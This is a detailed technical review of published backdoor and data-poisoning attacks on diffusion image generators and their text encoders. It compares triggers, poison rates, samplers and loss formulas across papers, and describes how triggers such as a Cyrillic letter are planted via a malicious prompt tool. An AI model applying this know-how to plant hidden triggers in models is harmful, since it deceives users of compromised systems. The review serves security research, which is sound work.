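The starting noise is at least as strong as the trigger, but the denoiser can detect the trigger by combining many pixels. A 14×14 box in three colours covers 588 values. Noise typically moves each value up or down by about 1, but it moves their average by only about 0.04. A trigger that raises every value by 0.2 would shift the average almost five times as much as noise typically does. In a 4×4 box, the same trigger would shift the average only 1.4 times as much as noise does, making it much harder to distinguish.

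BadDiffusion's results with the grey box fit this account. At what appears to be a 5% poison rate, enlarging the box from 14×14 to 18×18 pixels cut the errors by a factor of 4 to 12, depending on the target. With a 4×4 box, the error for the shoe target was 0.287, close to the clean model's 0.338. The stop sign trigger showed no clear trend with size, which may be because it has more internal detail than a plain box and so gives the denoiser other cues.

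Chen and colleagues found a similar limit for blended triggers. When they raised γ to 0.9, leaving only a tenth of the trigger, the success rate fell to 83.4% with one sampler and 79.1% with the other. With a very strong trigger, at a γ of 0.3, parts of it remained visible in the finished images. They attribute this to a lack of randomness, because the model relies on the noise for variety in its outputs.

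Their experiment with a white square supports that explanation. The square normally kept 10% of the noise. When they removed that too, a grey patch stayed in the corner of the generated digits. On CIFAR-10, the attack precision (the share of outputs within the range of real target images) fell from 75.3% to 40.1%. For a fixed target image, the error rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024.

### TrojDiff's rates for three kinds of target

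The TrojDiff experiments fine-tuned public models for CIFAR-10 (32×32 pixels) and CelebA (64×64 pixels) for 100,000 steps. They used two triggers, a picture of Hello Kitty blended into the noise and a white square in the bottom right corner. The attacks had three kinds of target: a class in the training data (horses for CIFAR-10 and a certain type of face for CelebA), a class from outside it (the handwritten digit eight), and a single picture of Mickey Mouse.

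Each rate or error in this table comes from 10,000 generated images. DDPM is Ho and colleagues' original sampler, and DDIM is the faster alternative, run here with 100 steps. The results use the altered versions of both samplers that TrojDiff requires.

| Data | Sampler | Trigger | Known class | New class | Fixed image (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DDPM | Blended | 90.1% | 99.3% | 0.000010 |
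| CIFAR-10 | DDPM | Patch | 79.3% | 99.8% | 0.000015 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDIM | Blended | 87.3% | 97.6% | 0.000022 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDIM | Patch | 81.5% | 98.7% | 0.000058 |
| CelebA | DDPM | Blended | 96.9% | 99.2% | 0.000010 |
| CelebA | DDPM | Patch | 92.4% | 99.7% | 0.00027 |
| CelebA | DDIM | Blended | 95.4% | 98.3% | 0.00011 |
| CelebA | DDIM | Patch | 91.0% | 99.4% | 0.00060 |

The rates are higher for the new class than for the one the model already knew, but much of that gap probably reflects the difference between the classifiers rather than better learning. Measured by attack precision, the model drew the known class (horses) at least as well as the new one (eights). With the DDPM sampler on CIFAR-10, precision averaged 75.9% for horses (73.2% for real test photographs of horses) and 75.4% for eights (77.0% for real eights).

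The blended trigger beat the patch by 4 to 11 points for known classes. For the digit, the patch led by about one point or less. Sampling error, which is under half a point for 10,000 images, is too small to explain the larger gaps. Differences between training runs could explain some of them, but Chen and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs.

Switching the sampler from DDPM to DDIM hardly changed the success rates, but the images matched the attack's targets less closely. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate for eights fell only from 99.6% to 98.2%, while attack precision fell from 75.4% to 65.0%, so the digit classifier kept accepting images that had become less like real eights. The error for the fixed image also rose with DDIM, by a factor of 2 to 11, but remained too small to matter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest error in the table corresponds to a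 typical deviation of about six brightness levels out of 256.

Chen and colleagues also varied two DDIM settings for the horse attack: the number of steps, from 10 to 1,000, and the amount of fresh randomness per step. The success rates changed by only a few points. The attacker's sampler removes the trigger by formula at every setting, which helps explain this stability. Attacks that leave the sampler unchanged don't have this correction.

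### Why one picture is easier than a class

If the target is a single picture, the denoiser can in principle calculate the noise exactly. Rearranging the general formula gives

```
ε = (x_t − a(t)·y − c(t)·r) / b(t)
```

Once the network has stored y and detected the trigger, everything on the right is known, and the answer is equally certain at every step. An early error also does little lasting harm, because y stays the same and later steps can still lead to it.

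When the target is a class, y could be any of thousands of horses. At step 1,000 the mixture contains almost no information about which horse it was, so the best possible estimate of the noise is an average over all horses and remains uncertain. The network has to determine the horse's pose and colour and the background gradually as the noise clears. These details also have to vary with the starting noise, or every output would look the same.

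Chen and colleagues also argue that an entire distribution takes more of the model's capacity than a single image. They cite CIFAR-10, where the FID on clean noise was 4.72 after the attack with horses, 4.80 with eights and 4.61 with the single image of Mickey Mouse. These differences are too small to prove anything, and the order is reversed on CelebA, with 5.65 for faces, 5.55 for eights and 5.80 for Mickey Mouse.

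The training set-up is better evidence of how difficult the researchers expected each target to be. They don't state a poison rate, and their description of the amounts is ambiguous, but it seems to mean that each training step used half as many eights as clean images, and a tenth as many copies of Mickey Mouse as clean images. If so, the attack achieved a nearly perfect result for Mickey Mouse, a fixed image, with a fifth as much target data as it used for the eights. A known class such as horses has a different advantage, because the model can already draw it and the attack only has to teach the model when to do so.

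### Random and deterministic samplers

BadDiffusion's success depends heavily on the sampler. Ho and colleagues' original procedure, the ancestral sampler, adds fresh noise after each step. Many faster samplers add none, so the starting noise alone determines the image. Chou and colleagues took backdoored CIFAR-10 models with a 10% poison rate and replaced the ancestral sampler with three faster ones. When the trigger was a stop sign that the model should reproduce in the same place, the error rose from 0.0095 to 0.128 with DDIM, 0.130 with DPM-Solver and 0.131 with DPM-Solver++. The clean model's error is 0.148, so the backdoor had almost stopped working. Chou and colleagues describe it only as "less effective" with these samplers.

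In the VillanDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues trace BadDiffusion's failure with deterministic samplers to a factor of two. At each step, the ancestral sampler subtracts about twice as much of the denoiser's estimate as a deterministic sampler does, then adds fresh noise that contains no trigger. BadDiffusion trains the denoiser to include half of the trigger in its estimate, which is enough for the ancestral sampler. A deterministic sampler subtracts less, so part of the trigger stays in the image, and the denoiser then receives mixtures that it never saw in training.

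VillanDiffusion's remedy is a number ζ, which is 1 for random samplers and 0 for deterministic ones. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, the weight of the trigger in the denoiser's answer becomes approximately

```
k(t) ≈ sqrt(1 − ā_t) / (1 + ζ)
```

Setting ζ to 1 reproduces BadDiffusion, while setting it to 0 doubles the trigger's weight, as a deterministic sampler requires. Chou and colleagues present their method as one framework for all samplers, which is true mathematically, but the attacker has to choose ζ before training, so each backdoored model suits only one kind of sampler. An attacker who publishes a model therefore has to guess which kind its users will run. This may not be hard, because deterministic samplers are much faster.

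The paper contradicts itself on one test of this theory, which varies η, a DDIM setting that makes sampling deterministic at 0 and random at 1. According to the main text, BadDiffusion works well at 0 and badly at 1, but in the appendix its error grows as the randomness decreases. If the theory is right, the appendix must be too, and BadDiffusion's earlier failure with fast samplers also supports the appendix. The main text has probably swapped the two values.

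### The same backdoor with different deterministic samplers

For the main experiment, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs with ζ at 0 and then generated images with a range of deterministic samplers. The errors below are for a 10% poison rate and the stop sign as trigger:

| Sampler | Trigger pattern, same place | Trigger pattern, shifted | Corner square | Shoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
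| UniPC, DPM-Solver, DPM-Solver++, DEIS | 0.0094 | 0.00044 | 0.0091 | 0.013 |
| PNDM, Heun, LMSD | 0.020 | 0.00085 | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| DDIM | 0.025 | 0.0012 | 0.025 | 0.040 |

With DPM-Solver, the error for the trigger pattern in the same place is 0.0094, compared with 0.130 for BadDiffusion. Twice as much training may explain part of the improvement, but hardly all of it, since BadDiffusion worked well with its own sampler after 50 epochs.

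DDIM's errors are 2.6 to 3 times those in the first row. For the corner square, DDIM's error is 24% of the clean model's, compared with 9% in the first row. Chou and colleagues say that a poison rate of about 10% is enough for a successful attack, which is more convincing for DPM-Solver than for DDIM.

The target made an even larger difference. Moving the same target pattern to another part of the image changed the error by a factor of about 20, although nothing suggests that one position is much harder to learn. At this poison rate the model seems to be on the verge of learning the backdoor, so small differences between training runs can have large effects.

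At a 30% poison rate, the ranking of the samplers changes. DDIM has the smallest errors, between 0.000004 and 0.000007, compared with 0.00008 to 0.00026 for the first group, though all of these errors are too small to see. The choice of sampler therefore matters most when the model has only partly learned the backdoor, and tests at high poison rates could easily miss the effect.

The table groups several samplers because their published results are the same. For three of the five targets, UniPC, DPM-Solver, DPM-Solver++ and DEIS agree in every printed digit of the error, the SSIM and the FID at all eight poison rates. PNDM, Heun and LMSD also agree with one another in this way. When the target is the trigger pattern in the same place, the rows differ only at the 20% and 50% rates. Accurate solvers of the same equation should give similar images, but identical results more likely mean that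 some rows come from the same runs or that the software used one sampler under several names. It is therefore safer to treat the ten deterministic configurations in the tables as evidence about three.

The tables also include ancestral sampler results that Chou and colleagues copied from the BadDiffusion paper. The models behind those results were trained with a different loss and for half as many epochs, so comparing them with the other rows doesn't isolate the effect of the sampler.

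### Latent and score-based models

Since VillanDiffusion takes a(t) and b(t) from the model under attack, it also applies to models with other schedules. In a latent diffusion model, the formula applies to the compressed grid instead of the pixels. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a latent diffusion model for faces, which had a 64×64 latent, for 2,000 epochs. They report success with the stop sign and the hat at a poison rate of 70%, far above the 10% they considered sufficient on CIFAR-10. For the glasses and the cat, they stress that the model kept its utility, with FID rising by at most 7.2% even at a poison rate of 90%. Only an attacker who controls the training could use such high rates.

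The larger images may be part of the difficulty, though a pixel-based model for CelebA-HQ needed much less poisoned data. VillanDiffusion succeeded on that model with a 20% poison rate after 1,500 epochs, but raised the FID by 25% to 85%. BadDiffusion slightly improved the FID on the same data after 100 epochs.

Score-based models differ more from the standard design. They keep the image at full weight and add noise until it hides the image, so a(t) stays at 1 while b(t) grows. The noise presumably hides most of the trigger too, which would make the trigger harder to detect. Chou and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10 themselves, then fine-tuned it with the stop sign as trigger and the hat as target.

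They also had to change the poisoned examples. In BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, r is normally a training photograph with the trigger pasted onto it, but at generation time the attacker adds the trigger to the noise without a photograph. For the score-based model, they therefore added examples in which r was the trigger alone. When the number of added examples was 70% of the size of the original training set, the attack reached a success rate of about 70%, measured with an error cut-off, and the FID rose by 12.7%.

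## How much poisoned data is needed, and why papers disagree

At a 5% poison rate, BadDiffusion probably produced its target about half the time after 50 epochs, and at 10% it nearly always did. Later researchers tried to reduce the amount of poisoned data by choosing a better trigger, but their papers disagree about how well this works. Han, Zhao and colleagues, in *UIBDiffusion*, a paper for the CVPR conference of 2025, report a success rate of 100% for their own attack at a 5% poison rate and 56% for VillanDiffusion. In 2026 Truong and Le compared both attacks with TooBad, also on CIFAR-10, and found much lower rates for the two older attacks, in the opposite order:

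| Poison rate | Tested by | UIBDiffusion | VillanDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Han and colleagues | 100% | 56% | Not tested |
| 5% | Truong and Le | 16% | 38% | 98% |
| 10% | Truong and Le | 74% | 96% | 99% |

The papers' results differ by 18 points for VillanDiffusion and by 84 points for UIBDiffusion. All three attacks build on VillanDiffusion's training objective, but they use different triggers and add them to the poisoned images in different ways.

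### A faint trigger borrowed from attacks on classifiers

A stop sign in the starting noise is easy to see. Han and colleagues wanted a trigger that people would overlook, so they adapted a known method of fooling image classifiers. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most of the pictures it is added to. In Han and colleagues' version, a small network proposes patterns, and a standard classifier guides it through this loss:

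```
L = −H( C(x ⊗ f + τ), C(x) )
```

C is the classifier, x is a clean photograph and τ is the faint pattern. The network also outputs f, a slight warping that ⊗ applies to the photograph. H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the two classifications differ more, so the loss is low when the altered photograph fools the classifier. The attacker then uses only τ as the trigger. VillanDiffusion pastes its trigger over part of a photograph, while UIBDiffusion adds τ to the whole photograph.

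Neither the diffusion model nor the target image appears in this loss, so the same trigger can be used with any model and any target. Han and colleagues suggest that the trigger works because it shifts the starting noise much as a visible trigger does. They support this with experiments but do not prove it.

The success rate depends heavily on the exact trigger pattern. It was 43.75% with an ordinary universal perturbation, 0% with a variant that includes warping, and 100% with the paper's own pattern. Another team that generates its own trigger could therefore get a very different result, even with the same general method.

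### A trigger fitted to the target

Truong and Le choose a trigger to suit both the victim model and the target. They keep the clean diffusion model fixed, give it random noise with a candidate trigger, and adjust the trigger until it moves the model's output towards the target. The model then has less to learn during fine-tuning. The search uses no training images and took about five minutes in their example, compared with two hours for 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

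These are their success rates for three target pictures on CIFAR-10:

| Poison rate | Altered images | Hat | Cat | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 250 | Over 85% | 83% | 81% |
| 1% | 500 | 93% | 87% | 86% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

At a 1% poison rate, both older attacks had a 0% success rate in the same tests. At a 3% poison rate, VillanDiffusion's success rate was 3% and UIBDiffusion's was 7%.

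TooBad also needs less training. At a 5% poison rate, its success rate came close to 100% within five epochs, after training on 12,500 altered images, counting repeats. VillanDiffusion reached 96% after 250,000. With a 0.5% poison rate over 50 epochs, TooBad also trained on 12,500 altered images, and it succeeded only slightly less often than at 5% over five epochs. For TooBad, as for BadDiffusion, the number of altered images used in training, counting repeats, seems to matter more than the poison rate.

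TooBad's search for a trigger may not explain all of its lead. TooBad also blends its trigger into the whole picture, whereas VillanDiffusion uses a patch. But blending alone can't explain the lead, because UIBDiffusion also alters the whole picture and did worst.

Trigger strength is a more serious complication. UIBDiffusion changes no pixel value by more than 0.04, while TooBad allows changes of up to 0.15, apparently in at most a fifth of the values. Measured by length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), UIBDiffusion's trigger is 1.80 and TooBad's can be up to about 3.7, if both papers use the same pixel scale. A stronger trigger is easier to learn. But the visible triggers that Han and colleagues measured were stronger still, at 6.21, and TooBad easily beat a visible stop sign at low poison rates, so the pattern probably matters as well as its strength.

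TooBad's advantage almost disappears when more of the data is poisoned. Truong and Le write that TooBad is best on every measure at a 10% poison rate, but VillanDiffusion has a higher SSIM at that rate (0.986, compared with 0.961 for TooBad).

TooBad needs only 100 altered images, but planting them on the web is not enough. The attack uses VillanDiffusion's altered loss, so the attacker still has to run the training. A low poison rate mainly helps such an attacker by shortening training and doing less damage to the model's utility.

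### The two set-ups compared

The two papers used much the same training settings for the CIFAR-10 comparison:

| Setting | Han and colleagues | Truong and Le |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Google's public CIFAR-10 model | A pretrained model of the same design |
| Target | Hat in the main tests | Hat |
| VillanDiffusion's trigger | A visible pattern | Stop sign |
| UIBDiffusion's trigger | Made with the classifier VGG or ResNet | Made anew, following the original paper's settings |
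| Fine-tuning | 50 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Learning rate and batch size | 0.0002 and 128 | 0.0002 and 128 |
| Sampler | Random, 1,000 steps | Random, 1,000 steps |
| Repetition | Not stated | Average of three runs |
| Success | The model generates the target; no cut-off stated | The output matches the target closely; cut-off in the appendix |

The papers use the same training length, learning rate, batch size and sampler type, so these can't explain the disagreement. The victim models may differ slightly.

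The criterion for success could have some effect, but it can't be the main reason for the gap on UIBDiffusion, because the average pixel error doesn't depend on a cut-off and also differs greatly between the papers. At a 5% poison rate, Truong and Le measured an error of 0.187, while Han and colleagues (2024), in the earlier version of their paper, give 0.0017 with one classifier and 0.0023 with the other. Different pixel scales could account for a factor of four, but these errors differ by a factor of at least 80, so the backdoored models must have produced very different images.

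The most likely cause is the trigger. Truong and Le had to generate their own, and similar patterns had already performed poorly in Han and colleagues' tests. Han and colleagues also found that a stronger trigger, made by multiplying the pattern by a larger factor, speeds up learning. With a factor of 0.1, they report 100% success with 2% poisoned data, although some of the images were of low quality. If Truong and Le's trigger was weaker than the original, UIBDiffusion would have been at a disadvantage, but their main text doesn't give the strength they used. Han and colleagues have published their code, and a rerun with their original trigger would help settle the question.

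The 56% success rate for VillanDiffusion has a different problem, which is that it conflicts with other results in the same paper. In the conference version, VillanDiffusion's SSIM at a 5% poison rate is 0.99. Failed outputs score close to zero, so a model that succeeded only 56% of the time should average not much more than 0.56. In the earlier 2024 version, the SSIM is 0.69, which fits the same 56% success rate much better. Han and colleagues seem to have changed the SSIM results without changing the success rate. If the SSIM of 0.99 is right, VillanDiffusion worked almost every time and UIBDiffusion had no real advantage at 5%.

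The number of images may also have been small. The 43.75% for the ordinary perturbation is exactly 7 out of 16, and 9 out of 16 would round to 56%. If the 56% does come from 16 images, its 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 77%, which includes Truong and Le's 38%. The sample size of 16 is only a guess from the arithmetic, and some of Han and colleagues' other rates, such as 99%, must come from larger samples.

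### Why success rises so steeply

Success rates for these attacks tend to stay near zero as the poison rate rises and then climb quickly. The SSIM values allow a comparison between the papers on the same measure:

| Attack and source | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, Han and colleagues | 0.0004 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VillanDiffusion, Truong and Le | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Not tested | 0.54 | 0.99 |
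| UIBDiffusion, Han and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| UIBDiffusion, Truong and Le | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Not tested | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The invalid entries are the black images that Truong and Le excluded. In Han and colleagues' conference version, VillanDiffusion almost always fails with 3% poisoned data but almost always succeeds with 5%.

One likely reason is that each output tends to be either the hat or an ordinary picture, rather than a mix. The sampler takes 1,000 steps, and the result of each step is the input to the next. If an early step moves the image slightly towards the hat, the next input looks a little more like a hat, so the denoiser can move it further. The same process can reinforce an early move towards an ordinary picture. A small improvement in how well the denoiser detects the trigger can therefore turn many failures into successes.

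A simple curve describes the effect. Suppose that each starting noise needs a certain amount of poisoned data before the trigger works on it, and that the logarithms of these amounts follow a bell curve. Then

```
ASR ≈ Φ( log2(p / p50) / s )
```

where p is the poison rate, p50 is the rate at which half the images show the target, and s is the spread, counted in doublings of the poison rate. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. For VillanDiffusion, Truong and Le's results at 5% and 10% give a p50 of about 5.5% and an s of about 0.49. The curve then predicts a success rate of 3.4% at a 3% poison rate, and they measured 3%. One more matching point is weak support for the exact shape, but the curve is good enough for rough estimates.

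On this curve, doubling the poison rate can raise the success rate from 16% to 84%. Raising it from 38% to 56%, the gap between the two papers on VillanDiffusion, takes only about a sixth more poisoned data, or a poison rate of 5.8% instead of 5%. Training for 58 epochs instead of 50 might also be enough. Differences in the visible trigger or between training runs could easily have the same effect. Truong and Le's 38% is also an average of three runs, so it could come from one good run and two failures.

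The disagreement about UIBDiffusion is much larger. Measured by SSIM, it reaches its halfway point at a poison rate of about 1% in Han and colleagues' results and about 7.5% in Truong and Le's. VillanDiffusion reaches its halfway point at 3.9% and 4.9%, respectively. A general difference between the two laboratories should have shifted both attacks' halfway points by a similar factor, so something specific to UIBDiffusion must have changed, most likely its trigger.

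Training for more epochs has a similar effect to raising the poison rate. Han and colleagues found that UIBDiffusion had a high success rate after 40 epochs at 5%, and reached 100% within the first ten epochs at 30%. Counting repeats, the model was trained on 100,000 altered images in the first case and at most 150,000 in the second. With DDIM, the attack needed a 10% rate for 40 epochs or a 70% rate for ten, which is at least twice as many altered images in each case. A shoe target was also harder than the hat, and needed 40 epochs at 10% to reach 100%. A test after 20 epochs could rank two attacks very differently from a test after 50.

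### How faint a trigger can be

There is also a limit that more training can't overcome. If a trigger is very faint, noise that contains it looks almost the same as ordinary noise. Any model that always reacts to the trigger must then sometimes react when it is absent. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, a trigger of length d sets this limit:

```
(target rate with trigger) − (target rate without trigger) ≤ 2·Φ(d/2) − 1
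```

With the reported trigger length of 1.80, the share of images showing the hat can differ by at most 63 percentage points between triggered and ordinary images. A success rate of 100% would therefore mean that at least 37% of ordinary images also showed the hat. Perhaps Han and colleagues measured the trigger on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, while the model works on a scale from −1 to 1. The length would then be 3.6 and the limit 93 points, so a 100% success rate would still mean that at least 7% of ordinary images showed the hat.

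So many stray copies should have raised the FID considerably, but with the shoe as target, Han and colleagues report an FID of 20.3 without poisoned data and 19.1 at a 5% poison rate. The trigger in the starting noise was therefore probably stronger than its published length suggests.

Another oddity supports this suspicion. A pattern that changes each value by at most 0.04 should barely affect a clean model, yet their model returned black images for triggered noise even when trained on no poisoned data. Truong and Le's failed models also returned black images, so both teams may have added more than the faint pattern to the noise. That would weaken the claim that the trigger is invisible when used, but it wouldn't explain why their results differ.

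The denoiser may also learn the wrong cue from the poisoned examples. As in VillanDiffusion, each one contains a full photograph that is missing at generation time. The photograph is a much stronger signal than a faint pattern, so the denoiser could learn to react partly to the photograph. A visible trigger would probably be less affected, because its signal is closer in strength to the photograph's.

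### Score-based models and larger pictures

Score-based models need far more poisoned data. Truong and Le tested all three attacks on such a model for CIFAR-10. The second column gives the results that Han and colleagues reported for their own attack:

| Poison rate | UIBDiffusion, Han and colleagues | UIBDiffusion, Truong and Le | VillanDiffusion, Truong and Le | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Not tested | 0% | 0% | 69% |
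| 30% | Not tested | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| 45% | Not tested | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| 50% | 12% | 65% | 70% | 98% |
| 70% | 29% | 69% | 72% | 100% |
| 90% | 34% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 98% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

TooBad again needs much less poisoned data, but its poisoning rate of 25% to 30% is still more than a hundred times the rate at which it began to work on the usual kind of model.

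This time Truong and Le report a much higher success rate for UIBDiffusion than its inventors did, 65% compared with 12% at a 50% poison rate. This makes it harder to argue that Truong and Le simply ran the rival attack badly. Han and colleagues say that their attack beats VillanDiffusion's published result, but they needed a 98% poison rate to do it. At a 70% poison rate, their success rate was 29%, while Chou and colleagues had reported a success rate of about 70% for VillanDiffusion.

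The pixel errors don't match the success rates. Truong and Le report a higher success rate than Han and colleagues (65% against 12%), but also a larger average error (0.412 against 0.10). If Truong and Le's successes were near-perfect copies, their failures must have had an average error of about 1.2, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They may have used another scale or failed to clip values that went out of range. Their success rates for VillanDiffusion also need confirmation, because a rise from 0% at a 45% poison rate to 70% at 50% would be very steep.

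For the CelebA-HQ face dataset, Truong and Le used a latent diffusion model. At a 5% poison rate, TooBad reached 98%, VillanDiffusion 32% and UIBDiffusion 19%. At 10%, the rates were 99%, 76% and 71%. These results are close to those for CIFAR-10, except that VillanDiffusion did worse here at 10%. Han and colleagues report 100% for UIBDiffusion on CelebA-HQ at a 20% poison rate, using a pixel-based model and a cat as the target, but they support this with sample pictures instead of measurements.

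### Who ran the comparisons

In both papers, the most successful attack is the one the paper introduces. The researchers knew their own method well and could adjust it until it worked, but they probably spent less effort on the older ones. Using the same settings for every attack reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. For example, 50 epochs at 5% poisoning is more than enough for TooBad but falls on the steepest part of VillanDiffusion's curve, where small differences in settings affect the result most.

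Truong and Le's test of UIBDiffusion is a rerun by another group, although a competing one. TooBad dates from June 2026, and no other group seems to have published a rerun of it yet. Its 98% success rate at a 5% poison rate is plausible, since it held for three targets and two kinds of picture, but the same two researchers ran all of those tests.

VillanDiffusion's result at 5% has better support. With a random sampler, it uses the same objective as BadDiffusion, so BadDiffusion's results are relevant too. For the hat target, Chou and colleagues' two conflicting error values for BadDiffusion correspond to SSIM values of 0.31 and 0.68. Han and colleagues first reported 0.69 for each attack, and Truong and Le found 0.54 for VillanDiffusion. Only the conference version of *UIBDiffusion* reports values far outside this range, at 0.99 for both attacks. A 5% poison rate with 50 epochs of fine-tuning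 therefore probably gives these older attacks a success rate between a third and two thirds, depending on the trigger and the training run.

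## Attacks on the tokenizer and the text encoder

A trigger in the starting noise works only if the attacker can supply that noise. With a text-to-image model, the attacker can put the trigger in the prompt instead, and may not need to change the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the text encoder alone is enough to control the picture, even though the encoder has 123 million weights and the denoiser has 860 million.

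This works because the denoiser receives only the text encoder's vectors, not the prompt. Suppose a backdoored encoder turns "a boat on a lake", with a trigger inserted, into exactly the vectors that the clean encoder makes for "a photo of Rick Astley dancing". From the same starting noise, the denoiser then performs the same calculation at every step as it would for the Rick Astley prompt and returns the same picture.

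By the same reasoning, a backdoored encoder that imitates a target prompt can succeed at most about as often as the clean model does when a user types that prompt directly, and it can't produce a target that the model is unable to draw.

### Training a copy of the encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, introduced the best-known attack of this kind, usually called Rickrolling. The attacker starts with two copies of the public encoder: a teacher that stays fixed, and a student that learns the backdoor and later replaces the original in the pipeline. Training needs only English text, for which Struppek and colleagues used captions from LAION. They assume that the attacker knows nothing about the rest of the victim's pipeline.

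The loss has two parts:

```
L_utility  = average of d( E(w), E*(w) )
L_backdoor = average of d( E(y), E*(v with trigger) )
L = L_utility + β·L_backdoor
```

E is the teacher encoder and E* is the student. Both w and v are ordinary captions, but the attacker inserts the trigger into v. The target text is y. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two sets of vectors point in the same direction. The utility loss keeps the student's vectors close to the teacher's on ordinary captions. The backdoor loss moves the student's vectors for every triggered caption towards the teacher's vectors for the target text. The weight β balances the two losses and was 0.1 in the main experiments.

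The usual trigger is a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter but has a different character code, so the tokenizer gives it different tokens. Emojis and whole words also work. The attacker still has to get the trigger into a user's prompt, and Struppek and colleagues suggest doing this through a malicious tool that offers to improve prompts.

The attack has two variants, which differ mainly in the target text y. In the first, y is a fixed sentence, such as "A large knife", that should replace the whole prompt. During training, the trigger replaces every "o" in the caption. In the second, the backdoor should only add an attribute, and the trigger replaces just one letter in each training caption. The target text is the same caption with the attribute in place of the word that contains the trigger. If the caption is "a cat on a sofa, artwork" and the trigger is in "artwork",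 the target text could be "a cat on a sofa, black and white photo", so the image should still show the cat and the sofa.

Training took 100 steps for the first variant and 200 for the second. Each step used 128 ordinary captions and 32 containing the trigger, a one-fifth share that the attacker is free to choose. The first variant therefore needed 3,200 triggered captions, and using more did not improve the results further. Even with twice as many triggered captions per step, 100 steps took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor.

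### Results without a success rate

Struppek and colleagues reported no success rate, because they considered the behaviour of a backdoored generator too qualitative for a single rate. They used several other measures instead:

- Target similarity is the cosine between the student's vectors for triggered prompts and the teacher's vectors for the target text.
- Clean similarity is the cosine between the student's and the teacher's vectors for prompts without a trigger.
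- Image match is the target CLIP score, times 100. A separate clean CLIP model computes it for pictures from 100 COCO captions per backdoor, each with one trigger character.
- The z-score measures how much more alike triggered prompts are than ordinary prompts. It is the difference between the two average similarities, divided by the variance for ordinary prompts.

They also measured FID. The table shows how the results for a replaced prompt depend on β, averaged over encoders with five different target prompts:

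| Weight β | Target similarity | Clean similarity | Image match | z-score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no backdoor loss) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 15.69 | 0.10 | 17.68 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 18.99 | 16 | 17.67 |
| 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 28.02 | 74 | 17.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 29.63 | 81 | 17.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 30.79 | 102 | 17.54 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 31.54 | 100 | 16.85 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 32.09 | −119 | 140.91 |
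| No utility loss | 0.99 | 0.27 | 29.06 | 525 | 155.49 |

Image match is the most informative of these measures because it has natural low and high reference points. It is 15.69 without a backdoor, and it averaged 30.31 when the clean model was given the target prompts directly, though that average covers a larger set of 35 prompts. At a β of 0.1 the backdoor scored 30.79, so a single trigger character had about the same effect as typing the target prompt.

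If each picture either matches the target as well as at a β of 0.1 or doesn't match it at all, these values suggest that the missing success rate would be roughly 22% at a β of 0.001, 82% at 0.005 and 92% at 0.01. At 0.005 the target similarity was only 0.71, so the vectors don't have to match exactly for the denoiser to draw the target.

The z-score is much less reliable. Its highest value, 525, comes from an encoder trained without the utility loss, which is useless for anything but the attack. Combined with CLIP's image encoder, it labels only 2% of test photographs correctly, compared with 70% for the clean encoder. It gives nearly every prompt similar vectors, so the variance in the denominator probably shrinks and inflates the score. Dividing by the variance rather than the standard deviation also makes ordinary values look large. If the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.1,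 the result is ten times a conventional z-score.

Utility fell little at moderate values of β. The FID rose from 17.05 for the original encoder to 17.54 at a β of 0.1, but it rose slightly more with the backdoor loss switched off, so the increase can't be due to the backdoor itself. Accuracy on the test photographs fell by about half a percentage point.

There is less evidence for added attributes than for replaced prompts. The z-score and image match apply only to replaced prompts, so the evidence for attributes comes from target similarity and sample pictures. Struppek and colleagues say that the attack sometimes failed to change the appearance of celebrities. When prompts were replaced, parts of the original scene could also remain, especially if the trigger was in an extra keyword at the end, and some prompts needed more than one trigger character.

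One encoder can hold many backdoors. With 32 target prompts, each with its own trigger, the z-score and target similarity fell, but the triggers still produced the intended pictures. Struppek and colleagues also put this encoder, unchanged, into an image search engine, which returned pictures close to the target prompts. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) presents BadTextTower, a broader attack on services that use CLIP to find or rank images. In one example, a clean generator makes several candidate pictures and a CLIP model with a backdoored text encoder chooses among them, so the attacker can influence the result without changing the generator.

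### One brand, three points of attack

Rickrolling's results don't show whether the encoder is the best place for a backdoor. Vice and colleagues' BAGM attacks allow a comparison because they target three different points in the text-to-image pipeline, each time to add a brand to the picture. The brand is McDonald's when the prompt contains "burger", Starbucks for "coffee" and Coca Cola for "drink".

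The attack on the tokenizer adds a rule to the program that turns words into token numbers. When the number for "burger" appears, the rule inserts the brand's numbers before or after it, or replaces it with them. The attack involves no training and leaves the networks unchanged, so utility on other prompts can't change. Vice and colleagues concede that an expert could easily find such a rule, but most users of a packaged program would never look for one.

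For the other two attacks, they fine-tuned either the text encoder or the denoiser on 250 pictures of each brand. They collected 3,000 stock images and kept 1,376, removing those with no logo, a competing brand, or only a small logo on a building. The captions used an ordinary word such as "coffee", so the model learned to associate it with Starbucks cups. Unlike Rickrolling, which uses a target sentence, this encoder attack is trained on pictures of the target.

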